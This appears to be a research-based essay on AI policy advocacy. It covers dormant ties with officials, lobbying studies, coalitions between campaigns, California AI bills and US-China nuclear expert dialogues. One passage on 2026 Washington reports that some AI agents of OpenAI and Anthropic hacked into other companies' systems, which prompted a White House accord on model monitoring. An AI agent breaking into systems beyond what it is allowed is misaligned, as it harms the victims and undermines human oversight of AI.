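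The executives' calls also arrived on ordinary days. When a serious AI accident opens a policy window, an official who handles the subject will hear from companies, journalists, other departments and every advocacy group that has their number. The official may be willing to talk to a dormant contact and still not get to the message for three weeks, while people they spoke to last month get a reply that afternoon. This is probably the best argument for staying in touch, and the dormant-tie studies don't test it because their callers faced no such competition.

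Confidentiality limits what an official can share. An executive can usually describe how their firm solved a problem, but an official negotiating a draft may not be free to reveal its contents, and will need to trust the analyst even to say which parts are still open. Walter and colleagues considered whether senior contacts might be warier of sharing confidential information with someone who had been out of touch for years. The executives they studied still got more from senior contacts overall, but the study did not measure whether anyone asked for confidential information.

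Governance ties also carry political risk, which is mostly absent from the business studies. A meeting with an advocacy group can end up in a public register or a newspaper. If the group has attacked the official's minister while the two contacts were out of touch, they no longer see the relationship the same way, even if they remember each other warmly. The textile manager could turn down his friend and frankly explain why, but an official in that position may find it safer not to reply at all. The analyst then can't tell whether the official has forgotten the tie or considers it dangerous.

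The kind of request probably matters most. The executives asked for advice, which takes an hour of the other person's time and flatters them a little. Asking an official to put an amendment in front of a senator, or to get a group into a closed consultation, is asking for a favour. It uses up the official's goodwill with other people, and the official takes the blame if it goes badly.

The ratings give some indication of which old contacts might do this. Formerly distant contacts supplied almost as much useful knowledge as formerly close ones, but scored about a point lower on trust, roughly the same as distant current contacts. An analyst can probably get information from almost any old contact who replies, but a risky favour only from the few who were once close. Levin and colleagues also warn that repeatedly reviving the same tie for plainly self-interested reasons could undermine trust,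 although they have no data on this.

The analyst has one advantage over the executives, because policy institutes produce things that officials need, such as a clear two-page note on what a new testing standard would require. An analyst who offers help in the first message asks little of the official and gives them a reason other than kindness to answer. None of the studies tested a revival that began with an offer of help.

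An institute could estimate r from its own records by listing the officials it has not spoken to for two or three years who still hold relevant posts, drawing some names at random, and writing to each with a modest question. Without the random draw, staff would pick the people they feel comfortable with. A small sample would give only a rough estimate. Five helpful replies from ten officials would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, and fifteen from thirty with a rate from 31% to 69%. The test would also measure only willingness to answer a modest question in a quiet month, so the rate for a favour in a busy month would presumably be lower.

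## When political change alters what a contact is worth

An official who returns an analyst's call after years of silence may no longer be able to help. For example, a senator's aide may have nothing left to offer once the senator loses a committee seat. This context loss is harder to notice than a departure, because it often has no clear date and no farewell email of the kind people usually send when they leave a job. An institute can therefore keep counting a contact as useful for months after an election has left that person powerless.

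### How an intact contact loses value

Sometimes a contact loses authority. An aide may still agree with an analyst about testing AI models, but the bill now goes through another office. Authority can also move between institutions while everyone keeps their job. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) described lobbyists who had focused on the White House for more than a year. When the administration published its AI framework in March 2026, they turned to Congress, which could carry out the framework or block it, though their White House contacts were presumably as friendly as before.

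In other cases an office keeps its power, but its officials stop working on the issue. Left-leaning groups that want to curb the power of large technology companies once found sympathetic Republicans. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, those groups now say that people with power in the Trump administration no longer consider the issue important. Mutual trust would not have helped the groups, because the Republicans who still cared were not making the decisions.

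The association itself can also become a liability. Much of the early money for AI safety work came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article on the movement's growing presence in Washington, reported that many other AI and biosecurity researchers distrusted the movement. These researchers claimed its billionaire backers, who often had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, were drawing attention away from problems such as bias and privacy. An aide who hears this from colleagues may decide not to forward the analyst's next paper, however good it is.

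The right response depends on why the contact has lost value. If authority has moved, the analyst can ask the old contact who has it now. If the subject has left the agenda, there may be little to do except wait. If the association embarrasses the official, another lunch will probably make things worse.

### Lobbyists who change subject when their politicians do

When a politician moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who knows them can either keep working on health and look for new contacts, or keep the contact and learn about defence. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examines this choice using the reports of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. Each report lists which of 76 subjects the work covered.

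They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. They treated a donation as a sign of an existing relationship because the median donation was only $500 and donations didn't systematically rise when a politician gained a powerful committee post or faced a close race. The sign is imperfect, since only 39% of a group of lobbyists with relatives in Congress had donated to those relatives, and the measure captured only 41% of the former-aide ties that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had used.

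Bertrand and colleagues then paired each politician who changed committees between one Congress and the next with every active lobbyist. For each of these 8.8 million pairs, they counted the subjects that were new to both people. They limited the count to new subjects because lobbyists may get to know a politician through a subject they already share. If the politician moves to a new subject and the lobbyist follows, their relationship is the more likely reason.

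The average pair had 0.16 new subjects in common, and connected pairs had between 17% and 77% more. The top of that range is too high because it does not account for some lobbyists both donating widely and taking on many subjects. After the researchers allowed for such differences between lobbyists and between politicians, connected pairs shared about a fifth more new subjects, or roughly one extra subject for every 33 connected pairs. Most lobbyists therefore did not retrain each time someone they knew changed committee.

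Lobbyists followed politicians only within their own party. Among pairs from opposite parties, the study found no following at all.

A lobbyist who follows a politician from health to defence keeps the contact useful by changing subject. An institute founded to work on AI can't do that so easily, so it will probably lose more than a lobbying firm when a contact changes committee. It can adapt somewhat, because AI matters in defence and health too. If it can write a useful note on AI in military procurement, a contact who has moved to the defence committee still has a reason to read it.

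### Connections against expertise

Clients paid more for connections than for expertise. Bertrand and colleagues found that a lobbying report was worth 8% to 10% more if it named a lobbyist connected to a politician working on the subject. Naming a specialist in the subject added 3% to 5%. They defined a specialist as someone who did at least a quarter of their work, by value, on the same subject every year. When they estimated what each lobbyist added, people with many connections still earned a premium and specialists earned none.

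Politicians may still value expertise despite this result, because prices depend on scarcity, and a company that wants an expert may already employ several or know a university that does. The study's data on who knows whom suggest that they do. Of the nonspecialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician, about 17% belonged to the other party, compared with about 26% of the specialists. Politicians evidently cross party lines more readily for someone who knows the subject. Even so, specialists from the other party made up under 8% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while nonspecialists from the politician's own party made up 59%.

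For an AI policy institute, the finding suggests that a reputation for knowing the subject will survive a change of government better than a friendship based on shared party. This is an inference, because the researchers compared experts with other lobbyists in the same Congress and did not follow them through a change of power.

Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones in the first year of George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. The two groups' total billings were closest at the start of the study period, under a Democratic president, and at the end, under a Democratic Congress. This is good evidence that connections can regain value they lost to political change. However, it is not a direct measure of old ties recovering, because some of the swing may reflect new lobbyists entering the business.

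Specialists gained little when their subject became popular. When spending on a subject rose by 10%, the number of lobbyists working on it rose by about 5%, and the share who were specialists fell. The average specialist earned no more than before. AI lobbying seems to have followed the same pattern. In Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*, Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, said that anyone who had lobbied on technology had probably rebranded as an AI lobbyist. An institute that waits years for AI to return to the agenda may therefore have to compete for officials' time with people who took up the subject only recently.

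### Washington after January 2025

Before 2025, members of both parties listened to AI safety advocates. Republicans were once open to making safety a key part of AI policy, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Some companies were too. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that AI could go "quite wrong" and that his company wanted to work with the government to prevent it. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. It also assigned federal agencies a long list of tasks, which gave their staff a reason to call outside experts.

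President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A career official who had worked on those tasks could stay in the same job but no longer need the experts' advice. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios reported that staff of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body for testing models, had not been invited to the summit, and that the administration planned to fire some of them.

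Companies changed position as well. *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked the new administration to block state AI laws. According to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), the White House's wish to see the leading AI companies succeed largely displaced talk of regulating them for the rest of 2025, and the states took the lead on safety.

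The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had focused on Congress, closed. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post about its closure, describes the group's reasoning that advocates can approach Congress, state legislatures, international bodies or standards organisations, but always to influence the companies that build the most advanced AI. On that view, an institute that loses a contact in Congress can still try the other routes.

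Official interest returned in 2026 after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, work with outside auditors and put a board committee in charge. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the agreement has no legal force, though its terms could later become law.

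On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had 120 days to recommend what role the government should have in regulating AI. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), at its first meeting the force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. AI safety researchers had worked on all three for years.

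Some officials were interested in AI for reasons other than safety, though. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". An official there might welcome a paper on stolen model weights but not one on licensing.

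### Who had access, and why

Company executives had access in September 2026. The Hindustan Times also lists people who attended the White House meeting without signing, including the heads of Microsoft and AMD. Everyone it names came from a technology company. On 3 December the task force again met the six signatories, who agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

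Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had barely been present in Washington a few years earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $1 million on lobbying and Anthropic spent $1.6 million, a record for each. The Jerusalem Post reported that AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., which raises money to support Trump.

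But the hacking incidents are a more likely cause of safety's return than access, which the companies already had in early 2025 and used to ask for fewer rules. The companies' ties and importance probably determined whom the White House invited to discuss safety.

The value of advocates' older contacts is harder to judge. News reports list who attended meetings but not whose papers officials had read beforehand, so advocates could have had some influence without being named. The task force's subjects overlap with the advocates' own, but after well-publicised hacking incidents, officials would probably have thought of cybersecurity without an advocate's memo.

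Advocates did get some new openings. Trump gave the task force responsibility for the government's dealings with public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also created demand for outside evaluators without naming a common auditor or a standard set of tests. An organisation that knows how to test models could gain influence through that work even without contacts in the White House.

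### When lost value comes back

A contact who leaves for another career is usually gone for good, but one who became less useful only because the political context changed may become useful again without doing anything. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that by June 2026, OpenAI was recommending mandatory government review of models. A safety advocate with a friend on the company's policy team could have had an ally on federal rules in 2023, something closer to an opponent in 2025 and an ally again in 2026, while the friend stayed in the same job. The company's positions may be less contradictory than they look, since a company can want one federal rule partly to avoid fifty state ones.

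The earlier half-life formula treats context loss as permanent, so it overstates the damage when standing can return. Suppose contacts lose their standing at a rate *a* and those who have lost it regain it at a rate *b*. The share in good standing then settles at

b / (a + b).

With a context-loss rate of 0.10 a year, as in the earlier table, and an average of four years out of favour (b = 0.25), the share settles at about 71%. If the loss were permanent, it would fall to 37% after ten years.

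These percentages don't account for contacts who leave their posts while an issue is out of favour. If an issue disappears for four years, 82 of 100 contacts in the hypothetical ministry will still be in post when it returns, compared with 45 of 100 in the legislature. An institute therefore has a better reason to maintain relationships through those years with officials who stay for decades than with congressional aides.

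The actual gap in Washington was shorter, about 20 months between the order's revocation and the accord. If tenure averaged three years, 11 or 12 of an institute's 20 contacts among career officials and congressional staff would still have been in their jobs at the end. Nearly all of Biden's political appointees would have left on the first day.

Even the contacts who stayed may not have regained their old importance. The officials Trump put on the task force came from intelligence, consumer protection, defence research and federal personnel management. An analyst who had spent years getting to know the staff of the AI Safety Institute would have found the subject back on the agenda but much of the authority over it elsewhere, though old contacts could still offer introductions.

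### Ties in both parties

The November 2026 elections changed the value of contacts again. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports at least 54 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 252 in the House, with some races undecided. The companies had prepared for this. Altman had visited Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, in June, when Republicans still controlled Congress.

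Closeness to Trump may now become a liability for technology companies. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the new majorities would investigate what they had done during the previous two years. Democratic congressman Gregorio Casar had already accused Trump of taking "millions from AI billionaires" and failing to protect the public.

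The conservative group Humans First, which advocates stricter rules, has tried to reach the right. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reported that the group organised a letter urging Trump to test the most powerful models before release, arguing that companies could not be trusted to police themselves. Others on the right also opposed the administration's hands-off approach, and Straight Arrow News' *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* described a split between them and officials close to Silicon Valley. But the accord still relied mainly on the companies to police themselves.

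The attempt also attracted suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* examined the group's links to effective altruism and quoted the Bull Moose Project, a conservative organisation, which claimed that the movement had hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover" while its staff, donors and policies remained overwhelmingly Democratic. An institute should expect Republican aides to hear this claim, even though it comes from an opponent of the movement.

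The broader objection is that ties spread across every party tend to be weak, and officials don't take risks for people they barely know. The finding that lobbyists did not follow politicians from the other party fits this, though few lobbyists may have tried to.

Whether the objection defeats the case for spreading ties depends on how thin the ties become. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an institute can maintain either 8 close ties or 24 thin ones. In an important month, a close contact has a 50% chance of doing a risky favour, such as proposing an amendment, and a thin contact has a 5% chance. Assume also that contacts decide independently, that only those in the governing party can help, and that each party is equally likely to govern.

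| Plan | Expected favours | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 close ties in one party | 2.0 | 50% |
| 4 close ties in each party | 2.0 | 94% |
| 12 thin ties in each party | 0.6 | 46% |

As with departures, dividing close ties between the parties leaves the average amount of help unchanged but nearly removes the risk of having none. Replacing close ties with thin ones loses that advantage. The objection is therefore a good argument against having only thin ties, but it gives little reason to avoid having friends in both parties.

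The table assumes that having a friend in one party doesn't make friends in the other less willing to help. That may be false, especially if either party suspects it was included only for cover. In this example, the divided plan would remain more likely than the one-party plan to produce at least one favour unless the chance that a close contact helps fell from 50% to below about 16%. At 16%, though, the expected number of favours would be two-thirds lower, which matters if the institute needs several people to act together.

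Divided government strengthens the case for keeping contacts in both parties. From January 2027, a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who can veto its bills. Under the Senate's usual rules, most bills also need 60 votes, and the Democrats will probably have fewer. An institute with close contacts only among Democrats could help write an AI bill but have no close Republican contacts to ask for the remaining votes.

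Distant contacts are still useful for information, as the executives found when they called people they had never been close to. A small institute could therefore keep many acquaintances to keep up with events and a few close relationships in each party for harder requests. Staff who have worked in a party will probably find it easier to build close relationships there, provided the institute is open about who funds it.

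## Coalitions between campaigns

Even an institute with close friends in both parties needs allies, because a senator listens more carefully when a trade union and a children's charity want the same clause. But a coalition can lose the ability to act together even while every pair of its members stays on good terms. A year after the vote on a chatbot bill, the directors of the charity, the union and the AI safety group that backed it may still have lunch together, but perhaps none of them could say what all three would accept in the next bill, or who would call which senator.

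### What members hold in common

Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared successful and failed attempts to build alliances for the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization. Groups needed common interests and a common way of describing the problem, but these were not enough to form a coalition. Their representatives also had to expect some gain from pooling resources, and to convince each other that they would keep their promises and settle the inevitable disputes.

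An agreement between groups can lapse without any of them changing their mind. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a research review, describes how this happened to Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion but once worked with other feminist groups against domestic violence and for equal rights. Those groups seldom discussed abortion in the early 1970s, but it became a central issue for them after the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade, and Feminists for Life struggled to find partners. Similarly, an AI safety group and a civil liberties group could agree on testing models one year and split the next over whether the government should be allowed to monitor who rents large amounts of computing power.

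A division of labour depends on members having staff to do their share. Van Dyke and Amos cite a comparison of 14 protests in which more people turned out when one organisation led the planning and others focused on mobilising. They also describe an alliance of unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin that lasted ten years, largely because the unions supplied support staff and means of communication. When that support declined, ideological differences and poor communication helped end the alliance.

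Suppose eight organisations campaigned together and each has an 80% chance of coming back, independently of the others. The chance that all eight return is only 17%, but the chance that at least six do is 80%. If the campaign can't work without two particular members, such as the only one with a lobbyist and the only one with a large mailing list, the chance that both return is 64%. A coalition is therefore easier to revive if several members can do each job.

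After the vote, a coalition partner's record of keeping promises survives mainly in the memories of the people who saw them kept. An interfaith coalition in Van Dyke and Amos's review lasted partly because its supporters could question representatives about what they had done on its behalf. Between campaigns, supporters have little to ask about, and a new director may see no reason to trust a union that kept its word to the previous director.

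### After the event

Levi and Murphy call an alliance that forms around one protest an event coalition. Its members need much less in common than organisations that meet often and plan together for years. Van Dyke and Amos give the example of the American campaign for clean food in the late 19th century, whose members never had to agree on why food should be clean. Western farmers joined because they feared big business in the East, and temperance campaigners joined because they thought impure food led to a taste for alcohol.

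Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) similarly suggests that coalitions of convenience suit quick mobilisation better than long-term coordination. But little holds such a coalition together once its target has gone. Gillham and Edwards describe one that was planning protests in Washington for late September 2001, against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Unions, churches and environmental groups had permits for marches, and other activists planned more disruptive action. By the morning of 11 September, the coalition had agreed on four demands and scheduled a press conference. After the attacks that day, the two institutions cancelled their meetings.

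A coalition can also lose its political target while the grievance remains. An American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House in 2008, although US troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to research that Van Dyke and Amos summarise, many Democrats had seen Republican leadership as the source of the problem and stopped taking part. An alliance against one administration's AI policy could lose members in the same way after an election, before the policy had changed much.

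A coalition's member organisations usually outlast it. Murphy and Pfaff (2005) found in *Thinking Locally, Acting Globally* that established national interest groups contributed far more to the Seattle protests than transnational movement organisations did. People who know several of these groups can help bring them together again. Past joint work and the connections of five activists explained which organisations joined Win Without War, the coalition against the invasion of Iraq. This is good evidence that old ties affect who takes part in a new campaign, but it doesn't show whether the coalition would have formed without them, or how much longer it would have taken.

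### The National Woman's Party after 1945

Some movements survive between campaigns by shrinking. The sociologist Verta Taylor gave the best-known account of this in a 1989 article on the American women's movement. She used "abeyance" to mean a holding process that keeps a movement alive in a hostile climate and connects one wave of activism to the next.

Her main case was the National Woman's Party, which had campaigned for the vote that American women won nationally in 1920. After 1945 the party was still working for an Equal Rights Amendment to the constitution. A popular book of 1947 dismissed feminists as severe neurotics, and the party was the only organisation that still called itself feminist.

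The party had about 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952. Its active membership fell from 627 in 1947 to 200 in 1952. At constant rates, these declines imply a half-life of 4.6 years for the general membership from 1945 to 1952 and 3.0 years for the active membership from 1947 to 1952. These half-lives don't measure how fast an individual's commitment faded, because the membership figures reflect recruits as well as losses and the leaders wanted a small party.

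*Abeyance structure* (Johsua, 2009) explains the five features that Taylor thought kept such a group alive. The most practical was long service, since a few people who stay for decades give an organisation more stability than many who come and go. Strong commitment kept them there when the rewards were few and success was unlikely. Centralisation helped maintain expertise and a minimum of activity even in the worst years. The party was also exclusive, so those who remained were much alike. Its culture helped members make sense of being on the margins.

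The party also bought a house in Washington in 1929 with help from its main benefactor, Alva Belmont, and some members used it as a hotel and second home, according to the National Park Service's *Belmont-Paul Women's Equality*.

*The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance* (Kaftan, 2020) summarises Taylor's view that abeyance preserves a network of activists, a repertoire of goals and tactics, and a shared identity. All of these passed in some form to the movement of the 1960s. Party members helped bring about President Kennedy's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961 and helped get sex included in the Civil Rights Act of 1964's ban on employment discrimination. Four of the ten people who signed the National Organization for Women's original statement of purpose belonged to the party, and the organization became the new movement's largest group. In the 1970s, lobbyists for the Equal Rights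 Amendment met at the party's house.

### What the small core cost

The party's cohesion limited its recruitment. Members fought in 1947 and 1953 over whether to expand, and the leaders preferred a small elite. A letter that circulated in 1947 accused Alice Paul, who dominated the party, of regarding everyone outside her circle as "the commonfolk".

The women's movement also lost breadth in these years. Rupp and Taylor (1987), in *Survival in the Doldrums*, studied it through interviews, letters and memoirs. They found a supportive community of mostly white, middle- and upper-class women, remote from black, labour and socialist movements and often highly conservative. They concluded that the group was too uniform to mount a broad challenge. Its exclusiveness helped members stay together but kept out people they needed in order to win. AI safety researchers who have trusted each other for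 ten years could have the same problem if none of them has ever worked with a union.

Campaigns that wait can also miss opportunities. The Australian National University's *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements* cites Sawyers and Meyer, who argued that American women's groups might have mobilised successfully in years when they had turned away from policy. It adds that in Australia, feminist offices inside government were hard to sustain once visible activity outside had declined. Likewise, if a campaign goes quiet after winning an AI law, there may be nobody to defend the agency that enforces it.

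Kaftan reports other criticisms. Bagguley, who studied the British women's movement, thought Taylor paid too much attention to formal organisations and warned that a movement of loose networks might cease to exist. Holland and Cable followed a local group in Knoxville, Tennessee, that went dormant and revived twice. They attributed the dormancy and revivals to the group's internal workings rather than to politics.

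More fundamentally, Taylor chose an organisation that survived, so her study can't show whether the movement would have revived without it. Turkey offers a rough comparison. The Turkish Women's Union dissolved itself in 1935, soon after women won the vote, and its members moved into the ruling party's charities. Kaftan finds no effective women's organisations from then until about 1960, and little activity before the 1980s. The Turkish movement therefore took about 50 years after suffrage to revive, while the American movement, which had kept its core, took about 45.

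Turkey had one-party rule and then military coups, so these two numbers are weak evidence. Still, they make it hard to claim that the National Woman's Party brought the American revival forward by decades. The better argument for the party is what its members contributed once officials and other women were willing to listen.

An organisation can also wait out idle years in less isolation if its members work in other groups. Johsua points out that Taylor's definition is ambiguous, since the structure that keeps a movement going could be either the dormant organisation or the other places where its activists spend the lean years. She applies both readings to the Revolutionary Communist League, a French far-left party that lost much of its membership in the 1980s. A loyal core kept the party's offices and printing press running, while members were also active in trade unions and associations.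 When protest picked up in the 1990s, they had wide contacts and recent experience.

This second route seems more promising for AI governance. If an AI policy group closes and one of its staff joins a children's charity, that person's skills stay in use and the next coalition has an ally inside the charity. But the new job may leave them no time to work on AI.

The National Woman's Party stopped operating as an independent non-profit in 2020, according to the Alice Paul Institute's *National Woman's Party*. The Equal Rights Amendment was still not part of the US Constitution then.

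### Two California bills

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft it and lead the campaign for it. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to require developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it on 29 September.

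Wiener announced the substance of his next AI bill, SB 53, at the end of February 2025. Encode, which had shortened its name, and Economic Security's California organisation returned as sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

Two of the three original sponsors regrouped around a new bill within five months of losing, which suggests that the defeat did not destroy the alliance. But five months is too short to test how a coalition survives an idle period. If contacts stay in their posts for three years on average, 87% would still be there after five months, and the senator was also the same.

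The second bill's success also does not show that the coalition had become stronger, since a weaker one might have won under the same conditions. SB 53 required less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Large developers had to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and whistleblowers were protected. A group of experts that Newsom had convened after the veto recommended more transparency in June 2025, and Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

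### Letters against federal pre-emption

On 11 May 2025, Republicans on a committee of the House of Representatives published a budget text that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This was a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Five days later, the National Association of Attorneys General sent Congress a letter of opposition from 40 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories. On 19 May, more than 100 organisations, including civil rights and technology workers' groups, sent another opposing letter. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

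Congressional leaders tried again in November, when they considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill. This time 36 attorneys general signed a letter, dated 25 November, about a week after the plan became public. Congress left pre-emption out of the bill, but in December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The second response was slightly smaller than the first and no faster, although the attorneys general had done the same thing six months earlier. The speeds are only loosely comparable because there was no published text to react to in November.

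The totals are also weak evidence of who came back. The association has 56 members, so at least 20 offices must have signed both letters. If each list were a random draw from the membership, about 26 would appear on both. Only an overlap much larger than 26 would suggest that the same group had returned, and even that could mean only that the same offices still disliked pre-emption.

The attorneys general did not have to rebuild a coalition. Their association has permanent staff and a routine for circulating letters on issues such as opioids and robocalls. Van Dyke and Amos found that organisations with several issues are more likely to enter coalitions. Such organisations may also keep an alliance usable through idle years more easily than an organisation devoted to AI, because other work keeps the members in touch.

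### Old allies or new alarm

Groups may mobilise quickly because the public is more concerned, rather than because they kept up their ties. Van Dyke and Amos describe threats as one of the strongest reasons for groups to form coalitions, sometimes across earlier divisions. Supporters also give more money when a loss looks likely, so the groups have less reason to compete for funds. A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws threatened consumer groups, unions and state officials at once, and many of them would probably have objected even if they had never worked together.

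Concern also grew between the two letters. By November 2025, several families had sued OpenAI over suicides they blamed on ChatGPT. An attorney general might have signed the second letter because of those cases rather than because of colleagues from the first.

The timing and order of signatures could help distinguish the explanations. If ties matter, organisations that campaigned together on SB 1047 should join a later letter sooner than organisations that had the same interests and resources but took no part. If public concern is the main reason organisations sign, both kinds should join at about the same speed, and newcomers should account for most of the growth. A coalition organiser could check this by recording when each group agreed to sign, which a published letter doesn't show.

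A letter of opposition is also easy for a coalition to produce, because the members only have to reject the same proposal. To negotiate a bill, they have to choose what to ask for and what to give up. If Congress offered national safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws, a children's charity might accept the deal as long as it kept state protections for minors, while a union might care more about state rules on automated firing. Old allies who know what the others can't accept would have an advantage in that negotiation, even if strangers could have written the letter just as quickly.

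## Official and expert channels that stopped and restarted

Old allies negotiate faster because they already know what the others can't accept. Rival governments need that knowledge more but have fewer ways to get it. An American official, for example, can't easily call a friend in a Beijing ministry to ask how it would react to a draft. Rivals depend instead on official and expert channels, which either side can close by not sending anyone.

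There are too few of these channels to calculate a half-life, but their histories show why they stopped, who was still there when talks resumed, and how much the two sides had to redo.

### Nuclear talks in Beijing and Hawaii

From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts met once or twice a year to discuss nuclear weapons, while their governments held almost no official talks on the subject. Serving officials and military officers attended in a private capacity, which made this a Track 1.5 dialogue. In *Taking Stock*, a review for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Roberts (2020) counted 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The US Department of Defense paid for the American side.

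*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) describes how slowly the participants began to speak freely. At first the Chinese delegates read out prepared positions. After three to five years they knew the Americans well enough to say which policies Beijing was reviewing or debating, and from the late 2000s they regularly disagreed with each other in front of the Americans. Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away from the first rounds. They then attended but sat along the back wall and hardly spoke, and eventually they took seats at the table and presented papers.

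The two sides also needed four or five years to reach a common understanding of basic terms. "Deterrence" sounded like blackmail to the Chinese participants, so they were alarmed when an American talked of strengthening it. They took "strategic stability" to cover the whole relationship between the two countries, while the Americans meant the prevention of nuclear crises and arms races. Some of this work can survive a long break in the talks because it is written down. Santoro (2022) notes in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that scientists from both countries published a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms in 2008, but that experts went on disagreeing about some of the words.

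The three to five years of rebuilding included only four to seven meetings at the dialogue's pace. People who met every month could hold that many in well under a year. It is less certain that they would trust each other by the end, because part of the trust may have come from waiting to see whether anyone leaked.

The people who wrote these assessments had all taken part in the dialogue. Santoro helped to organise it, and the Pentagon agency that had funded the talks also sponsored his review with Gromoll. The assessments are probably reliable on how long it took before people spoke openly. Their conclusion that both countries gained from the talks deserves more caution. Santoro later wrote that nobody can know whether the meetings moved the two governments closer to official talks.

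### Why the nuclear talks ended

The US side suspended the dialogue in 2019 because Washington stopped paying for it, but Chinese participation had already fallen. Santoro and Gromoll report that the Chinese side was unable to hold the Beijing rounds in 2018 and 2019 and sent less senior people to Hawaii. No missile-force officers came to the last meeting. China had also refused for years to move to official talks, one of the Americans' main goals for the dialogue.

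Context loss came first and disuse followed, in the terms used for an analyst and a senator's aide. Relations between the countries worsened from about 2017, and the talks soon drew less senior participants. A private foundation could have replaced the Pentagon's money and kept the experts meeting, but it couldn't have made Beijing send generals.

Unofficial contact had nevertheless survived earlier quarrels better than official contact did. US arms sales to Taiwan angered the Chinese participants but rarely delayed a round of unofficial talks by much. The two defence ministries had officially discussed nuclear issues only once, in April 2008. They agreed on a second session, but China postponed it later that year over an arms sale to Taiwan, and it never took place. The retired Chinese general Yao Yunzhu describes this in Roberts' collection. She also lists a dialogue between the two countries'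 scientists that began in 1988 and was still running in 2020.

These differences may arise because a government can easily show anger in public by cancelling an official meeting, while cancelling a closed conference of scientists shows very little. An AI dialogue between laboratories or universities may therefore last longer through a bad period than one between ministries, but the lack of official standing that protects it also means it settles less.

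### Shanghai in March 2024

The gap in the experts' meetings was shorter than the five years usually cited. In September 2020, Roberts and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association held an online workshop for the core group, with about a dozen experts from each country. Santoro mentions a few other online contacts during the pandemic. If that workshop counts, the gap before the Shanghai meeting was at most three and a half years.

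The dialogue was not running when the Washington Post reported in June 2021 that China was building more than 100 new missile silos in its western desert. Chinese experts might not have disclosed the silos beforehand in any case, since secrecy about a small arsenal was part of China's strategy. But once the photographs were public, Americans who had known those experts for a decade could have asked what the silos were for and compared the answers with what they had heard in earlier years.

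Reuters revealed in June 2024 that American and Chinese delegates had met in Shanghai that March for two days of Track II talks on nuclear weapons. Santoro organised the American side, which had about half a dozen participants, including former officials. The Chinese side included scholars and several former officers. When the Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan, the Chinese delegates said it would not. They said they were convinced that China could win such a war by conventional means.

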